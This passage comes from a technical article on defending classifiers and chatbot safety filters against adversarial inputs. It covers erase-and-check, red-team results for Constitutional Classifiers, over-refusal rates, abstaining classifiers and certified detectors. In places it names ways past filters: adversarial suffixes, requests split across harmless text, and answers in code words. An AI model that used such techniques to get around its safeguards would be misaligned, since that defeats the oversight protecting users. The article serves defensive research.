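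Filters for harmful prompts face a similar attack. Adding a string of apparent nonsense to a forbidden request can make a chatbot answer it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, defend against this with a procedure called erase-and-check. It works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads:

1. A safety filter checks the whole prompt.
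2. The procedure erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens, and the filter checks each shortened version.
3. If the filter objects to any version, the procedure rejects the prompt.

Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request of 12 tokens, and an attacker appends 15 more. With $d = 20$, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure rejects the prompt whatever the 15 tokens were. The share of harmful prompts that the filter catches without an attack is therefore also a guaranteed detection rate for every suffix of up to $d$ tokens. This rate was 92% with Llama 2, a general language model, as the filter, and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. The 100% figure comes from only 120 prompts, so the true miss rate could still be 2% or 3%.

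Each additional check makes the procedure more likely to reject a harmless prompt, because any check can raise a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged one text in a thousand and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 2.1% of harmless prompts. In practice, with $d = 20$, the procedure accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

The procedure needs much more computation against stronger attackers. If the extra tokens can appear as one block anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try erasing every block. If they can be scattered, it has to try erasing every combination of tokens, which means checking about 768,000 versions of a 30-token prompt with up to six insertions. With DistilBERT, checks against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on average. The procedure still accepted 99.2% of harmless prompts, so the filter's errors on different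 versions were far from independent. Kumar and colleagues had trained the filter on shortened harmless prompts, which probably helped.

Erase-and-check does not certify harmless prompts. Its developers argue that users have little reason to make their own safe requests look harmful. This is reasonable when the user writes the whole prompt, but less safe when a chatbot reads web pages or emails, because a third party could plant a harmful sentence there to make the chatbot refuse. The guarantee also covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewords the request, the guarantee applies only if the filter would have caught the new wording anyway.

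### What deployed filters cost

AI companies that run such filters at scale rely on attack tests instead of certificates. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters trained on synthetic examples that follow a written list of permitted and forbidden content. On 5,000 real conversations, these filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

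Attackers then found two ways past filters that judged the prompt and the answer separately. They scattered a forbidden request across harmless text for the model to reassemble, or had the model answer in code words that made sense only when read with the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a filter that reads the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the compute needed by screening all traffic with a lightweight filter that passes only suspicious cases to a better one. The lightweight filter can have a high false positive rate because the cases it flags are checked again rather than refused.

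In the newest version, the first filter is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter. Human testers attacked each system with questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a success if one method drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

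| System | Successes and attempts | Refusals in normal use | Added compute (oldest system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for both | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then better filter | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then better filter | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. One success in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the oldest system's rate of 0.019. The systems also protected different versions of Claude. The time that attacks took is better evidence. Testers found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the oldest system, at an average of 27 hours each, and found none against the newest in about 1,700 hours.

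Refusals rose slightly between the last two systems, from 0.036% to 0.050%. These figures include correct refusals, so the filters must have blocked a smaller share of harmless queries. Erase-and-check's 2% would mean at least forty times as many refusals.

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms for a more capable model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters handed some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely by subject. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. For biologists, the filter was close to a detector that always raises an alarm. Outside tests showed a similar pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals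 on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, while another testing company saw the weaker model take over on only about 8% of a broad set of tasks.

Anthropic describes the choice as a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Widening the margin has the same effect as lowering a detector's threshold. A better filter can reduce false alarms without letting more harmful requests through. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology filter on more detailed rules, which cut the number of biology requests handed to the weaker model by about 85%. The company says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement contains no figures. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable there,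 and accepted that the filters would still block some harmless work.

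## Refusing suspicious inputs instead of classifying them

Developers of image classifiers have long hoped to gain robustness by keeping an accurate but fragile classifier and adding a detector of adversarial examples that refuses suspicious pictures. Like a chatbot behind a filter, the classifier itself is unchanged, so it makes no new mistakes. But the detector also refuses some pictures that nobody has tampered with, and a human reviewer or a slower system has to handle those.

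Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, count a refused clean input as an error and a refused attacked input as a success, because refusing is worse than a right answer but better than a wrong one. They prove that if the boundaries between the classes stay fixed, refusing a larger set of inputs always raises the clean error and lowers the error under attack, because the system refuses some clean inputs it would have classified correctly and some attacked inputs it would have misclassified. A system that refuses everything has a clean error of 100% and no errors under attack.

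The earlier one-dimensional example, with equally common classes and a threshold of 0, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the system now refuses every input within a certain distance of 0, and an attacker can move inputs by up to 0.5.

| Refuses inputs within | Clean inputs answered correctly | Clean inputs refused | Attacker can get a wrong answer | Correct when clean and never wrong under attack |
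|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no refusals) | 84.1% | 0% | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| 0.25 | 77.3% | 12.1% | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 24.2% | 15.9% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| Any distance | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the system refuses inputs within 0.5 of the decision boundary, the attacker gets wrong answers only on the 15.9% of inputs that the ordinary classifier already gets wrong. But the system also refuses 24.2% of clean inputs. *Playing it Safe* (2019) uses a similar rule as its baseline, an adversarially trained classifier that abstains near its decision boundary. Training the classifier and the refusal region together gave better accuracy and robustness than the baseline.

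The last column peaks at 77.3%, when the refusal distance is half the attacker's budget. A classifier that never refuses has the same robust accuracy against an attacker with half that budget. This match is an instance of a general theorem.

### A robust detector yields a robust classifier

Tramèr studies a system $f$ that returns either a label or a refusal, written $\bot$. Its robust risk with detection is

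$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big].$$

The system succeeds on an input if it labels the clean version correctly and either labels or refuses every altered version without error. From any such system, one can build a classifier that never refuses, whose clean risk is no higher and whose robust risk at $\varepsilon/2$ is at most the original system's risk at $\varepsilon$. The classifier works in two steps:

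1. Run $f$ on the input. If $f$ returns a label, return that label.
2. If $f$ refuses, search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ for an input that $f$ accepts, and return the label of that input. If there is none, guess.

This works for any clean input $x$ on which $f$ succeeds, even after an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If $f$ labels the altered input, the label is correct. If $f$ refuses it, the search will find an accepted input, because $x$ itself is within range. Any input the search returns is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered input and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so $f$ labels it correctly too. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many by replacing a garbled message with the nearest valid one.

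The construction also works in reverse. Refusing every input whose predicted label changes somewhere within $\varepsilon/2$ turns a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. Clean accuracy then falls to the classifier's robust accuracy, from 84.1% to 77.3% in the table, because the detector refuses clean inputs close to a decision boundary.

The search in the second step is far too slow to run for a deep network. But it needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computation. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, and accuracy falls short only on new images. So a slow classifier with record robustness would be nearly as surprising as a fast one. This argument is weaker because nobody has proved that heavy computation at test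 time can't help.

### Trade-offs that refusing cannot avoid

Limits that hold for every possible classifier carry over to systems that refuse. If no classifier can reach a certain combination of clean and robust accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$, no refusing system can reach it at $2\varepsilon$. (Tramèr's paper prints $\varepsilon/2$ at this point, but the theorem only yields $2\varepsilon$.)

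In Tsipras and colleagues' example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.06. By the theorem, the same limit applies at 0.12 to systems that can refuse inputs. Here it also holds at 0.06, because the attacked inputs look exactly like some clean ones, so a system that refuses the attacked inputs must refuse those clean ones too.

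Proofs that a robust classifier would take too long to compute do not carry over, because the classifier in the theorem is itself slow.

The definition of success also favors detectors. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) points out that several studies, including Tramèr's, treat the refusal of any perturbed input as valid. Under this definition, a system could refuse an image that changed by one brightness step without penalty, although saving an image in a compressed format often changes it more. The refusal rate on unmodified test images may therefore understate the rate in practice.

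### What published detectors had implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. He added each detector's false positive rate, its share of missed attacks and the classifier's clean error to get an upper limit on the robust risk. For a detector by Raghuram and colleagues, for example, these were 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ-2 budget of 4, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56%. If so, the theorem implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%. On handwritten digits, the same group reported success at a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, which would let an attacker turn one digit into another.

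Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any then known. Some gaps were small, with one claim implying 7% where the best known classifier reached 5%, and another implying 43% against 36%. A third implied 75% against 30%. None of the papers mentioned that its method would amount to a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors. The survey excluded detectors that reported only an AUC, because an AUC gives no useful bound on the robust risk.

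Certified defences allow a better comparison, since their figures hold against every attack within the budget. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at an ℓ-infinity budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%. The detector, which could refuse inputs, thus roughly matched the classifier's robust accuracy at twice the budget, as the theorem suggests. Tramèr treats the match only as supporting evidence, because with unlimited time one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget.

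### Training with an abstain class

The certified detector in that comparison comes from Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*. They gave a classifier one extra output, the abstain class $a$, and trained the whole network together. If $z_k(x')$ is the score of class $k$ at the altered input $x'$, the network passes verification on an input with label $y$ when

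$$\max\big(z_y(x'),\,z_a(x')\big) \ge z_k(x')$$

for every wrong class $k$ and every $x'$ within the budget. Either the true class or the abstain class must beat each wrong class, and which of them does so may change from point to point. An ordinary certificate would require the true class to win everywhere.

The loss has three parts:

$$L_{\text{robust}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{robust-abstain}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{clean}}.$$

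- $L_{\text{robust}}$ is the usual worst-case loss for the true label.
- $L_{\text{robust-abstain}}$ takes the loss for the true label or the loss for abstaining, whichever is smaller, at the worst point within the budget.
- $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss for the true label on the unaltered input.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) supplies upper bounds for the two worst-case parts.

A network can satisfy the robust-abstain part of the loss by refusing every input. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the abstain class a probability of 99.9% on every input and each other class 0.01%. Its robust-abstain loss is only 0.001, and it passes verification on every input. Its clean loss is 9.2, four times that of a uniform guess among the ten classes. The robust part also penalises this network, but it requires the true label under attack, a requirement the abstain class is meant to relax. The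 clean part requires the true label only on unmodified inputs.

The weight $\lambda_2$ therefore decides how readily the network refuses. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) write that larger values give more robust networks. In their printed loss, however, $\lambda_2$ multiplies the clean part, so larger values should favour clean accuracy.

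### Several abstain classes

One abstain class may be too few, because attacked inputs can lie on different sides of the clean ones. Baharlouei and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which a third of the inputs are clean and cluster around 0, and the rest are attacked and cluster around −10 and 10. A network with no hidden layer and one abstain class can only split the line at a single point. Splitting it at 5 gives an error rate of 33.6%, since half of the attacked inputs get through. Refusing everything would be slightly better, at 33.3%. With two abstain classes, the network can refuse inputs below −5 and above 5, which brings the error rate below 1%.

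Adding a layer that merges the abstain classes into one would have the same effect in theory, but IBP's bounds become looser with every layer. In a test on 400 points, IBP certified 14 through abstention and failed on 13 for a network with two abstain classes. For an equivalent network with one more layer and a single abstain class, it certified 8 through abstention and failed on 21.

A network with several abstain classes may not use all of them. In the one-dimensional example, training can start with both abstain classes to the right of the clean inputs. It can then reach a nearby local minimum where the two classes are redundant and no small change to the weights moves either one to the left. In larger networks, a few abstain classes catch nearly all the attacked images and the rest go unused. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy. On CIFAR-10, a shallow network did best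 with four abstain classes and did worse with ten than with one.

Their remedy uses a quantity that the verifier already computes. To check an image against a wrong class, the verifier gives the true class and each of the $M$ abstain classes a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It then tests whether the weighted average of their scores beats the wrong class throughout the IBP limits. If the average does, so does the highest of the scores. An idle abstain class has a weight near zero on almost every image, so training adds the penalty

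$$\mu \sum_m \max\Big(0,\ \frac{\gamma}{M+1} - \bar\eta_m\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar\eta_m$ is the average weight of class $m$ over a batch of images. The penalty is zero once every class carries at least the minimum share, which $\gamma$ sets, and $\mu$ controls its strength. With the penalty, performance stayed about the same from four abstain classes to ten, so there was no need to search for the best number.

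Degeneracy is a much milder failure than collapse to a constant output. A degenerate network still labels clean images and refuses attacked ones, but it behaves as if it had fewer abstain classes.

The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for deeper networks.

| Training | 8/255: clean / certified | 16/255: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, no abstain class | 49.5% / 31.6% | 31.0% / 21.9% |
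| One abstain class | 44.4% / 36.4% | 33.6% / 32.1% |
| Several abstain classes | 43.3% / 38.6% | 33.8% / 35.4% |
| Several, with a tighter verifier | 43.3% / 42.5% | 33.8% / 37.2% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, a single abstain class raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. At 16/255 it improved both, although two thirds of clean images still got no correct answer. Using several abstain classes instead of one added 2.2 points of certified accuracy at 8/255, and checking the same network with a more precise verifier added another 3.9.

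At 16/255, networks with several abstain classes have a higher certified accuracy than clean accuracy. This is impossible under Tramèr's definition, which counts any failure on the clean input as a failure of the system. The certified figures must therefore include some images that the network does not label correctly when clean, presumably because it refuses them. A network that refused every input would have 100% certified accuracy by this measure, so the measure is not very informative without clean accuracy.

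### Refusing inputs with a small margin

An abstain class requires a new network. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, return to the original hope of leaving the classifier as it is. Their starting point is that a small change can't carry an input far past a decision boundary. Let $q(x)$ be the margin, the highest class score minus the second highest, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of the list of scores. If a change $\delta$ alters the predicted class, then

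$$q(x+\delta) \le \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 - q(x).$$

To prove this, let $y$ be the predicted class before the attack and $k$ the one after it. The clean margin is at most the lead of $y$ over $k$ before the attack, and the attacked margin is at most the lead of $k$ over $y$ after it. These two leads add up to the change in the difference between the two scores, which is at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$.

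A defender who sees only the altered input doesn't know the clean margin, but does know that it is never negative. Refusing every input with a margin below $\sqrt2 L\varepsilon$ therefore catches every successful attack within the budget, by any method. It also refuses every clean input with a margin that small. The ordinary Lipschitz certificate gives exactly these clean inputs a radius below $\varepsilon$, so a certified classifier would answer them without a guarantee.

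Full certification needs a network with a known Lipschitz constant. Zhang and colleagues used SortNet, whose architecture fixes the constant at 1, on CIFAR-10. The TPR, here the share of successful attacks that the system refuses, was 100% at every budget. The FPR, the share of clean images refused, rose quickly:

| ℓ-2 budget | FPR, margin rule | FPR, refusing inputs with a certified radius below the budget |
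|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86.0% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 100% |

The two rules are algebraically identical when they use the same Lipschitz bound, so the difference between the columns must come from how each radius was calculated or from the test images. Zhang and colleagues instead present it as an advantage of their reduction.

The inequality also gives a weaker guarantee that requires fewer refusals, and Tramèr's factor of two reappears here. If the system refuses only inputs with a margin below half of $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, every clean input that it accepts has at least that margin. A successful attack on such an input leaves it with a margin of at most the same threshold, so the system refuses it. On SortNet, refusing 58.5% of clean images would protect the accepted ones up to a budget of 1.0, whereas the full guarantee would require refusing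 95%. The weaker guarantee doesn't cover clean images that the system would have refused, so an attacker could start from one of these and move it to where the system accepts it with the wrong label.

### Detectors for ordinary networks

Ordinary networks have no useful global Lipschitz constant, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local one for each input. The detector attacks the picture it has received, taking ten steps within the budget, and compares the margins of the predicted class before and after. Call these $m$ and $m'$, where $m'$ is negative if the label changes. The estimate replaces $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ with $m - m'$, and the basic detector refuses the picture if

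$$m + m' \le m - m', \quad \text{that is, if } m' \le 0.$$

The detector refuses a picture exactly when its own ten-step attack reaches the decision boundary. An attacked picture lies within the attack budget of the original, which has a different label, so a good search starting from the attacked picture should cross the boundary. The false positive rate is therefore the success rate of the ten-step attack on clean pictures. A refined version adds a second search, for a nearby point with a larger margin, and also refuses whenever the first search changes the label.

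The next table gives results for the refined version on CIFAR-10, with an ordinary classifier and with one adversarially trained at an ℓ-2 budget of 0.5. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image alters each colour value by about 2.3/255.

| ℓ-2 budget | Ordinary classifier: TPR / FPR | Adversarially trained classifier: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% / 15.6% | 99.0% / 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 100% / 29.9% | 99.2% / 7.6% |
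| 0.3 | 100% / 75.8% | 99.0% / 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% / 93.6% | 99.6% / 32.2% |

At a budget of 0.5, the detector in front of the ordinary classifier refuses almost everything, including 93.6% of clean pictures. A system that refused 93.6% of all pictures at random would catch 93.6% of attacks. Zhang and colleagues note that a detector that refuses everything meets their definition of a certified detector but has a false positive rate of 100%, so they report both rates.

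Adversarial training cut the FPR from 93.6% to 32.2% and kept the TPR above 99%. The detector's rule stayed the same, but the retrained classifier's labels are harder to alter, so the ten-step attack succeeds on fewer clean pictures. Contrary to the original hope, a tolerable refusal rate at this budget required retraining the classifier, and adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. An operator would have to count the classifier's additional errors along with the 32.2% of clean pictures refused.

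The results look much better at very small budgets. For a vision transformer on ImageNet at a budget of 0.1, the refined detector had a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 3.6%, compared with 89.5% and 11.2% for an earlier detector. But a change of 0.1 spread evenly over an image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels alters each colour value by about a fifteenth of one brightness step. At a budget of 1.0, the refined detector's FPR was 26.6%.

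A detector can also start giving nearly the same answer to every input without being modified. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested methods for finding poisoned training images, which an attacker plants to give a model a hidden trigger. When the largest class of digits outnumbered the smallest by 100 to 1, one existing method caught every poisoned image but also flagged 84.3% of the clean ones. At 200 to 1, it flagged only 0.1% of the poisoned images and 0.2% of the clean ones. Their own method uses clean examples to set its threshold to meet a chosen limit on the FPR.

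### What the per-sample certificates cover

Zhang and colleagues also report how many refusals they can certify for ordinary networks. They certify a refusal if the local estimate is at least as large as the slope between the attacked picture and a reference point. For the basic detector, that point is the clean original. For the refined detector, the slope also depends on the original. On CIFAR-10, between 62% and 80% of successful attacks met the refined detector's condition.

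This guarantee is much weaker than SortNet's. Checking the condition requires the clean original, which an operator never sees. The check also covers only one attacked picture at a time, and it establishes only that the detector refuses that picture, which the operator could find out by running the detector.

The certified share also depended heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that searches for a wrong answer with the largest margin. At a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the refined detector still refused every successful attack, but the certified share fell from 79% to 31%. A more thorough local search raised that share to 99%. On ImageNet, the attack both changed the label and evaded the basic detector on up to 2.8% of images. For the refined detector, the figure was up to 0.9%.

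These are good results against that attack, but a large margin is not quite what an attacker needs. The basic detector refuses whenever its ten steps change the label, so the attacker needs a wrongly labelled picture whose label those steps don't change, for instance because the gradients are misleading. A perfect search would always find the original picture, since it is always within reach. An attack aimed at the search itself would be a harder test of how far the ten-step search falls short of a perfect one.
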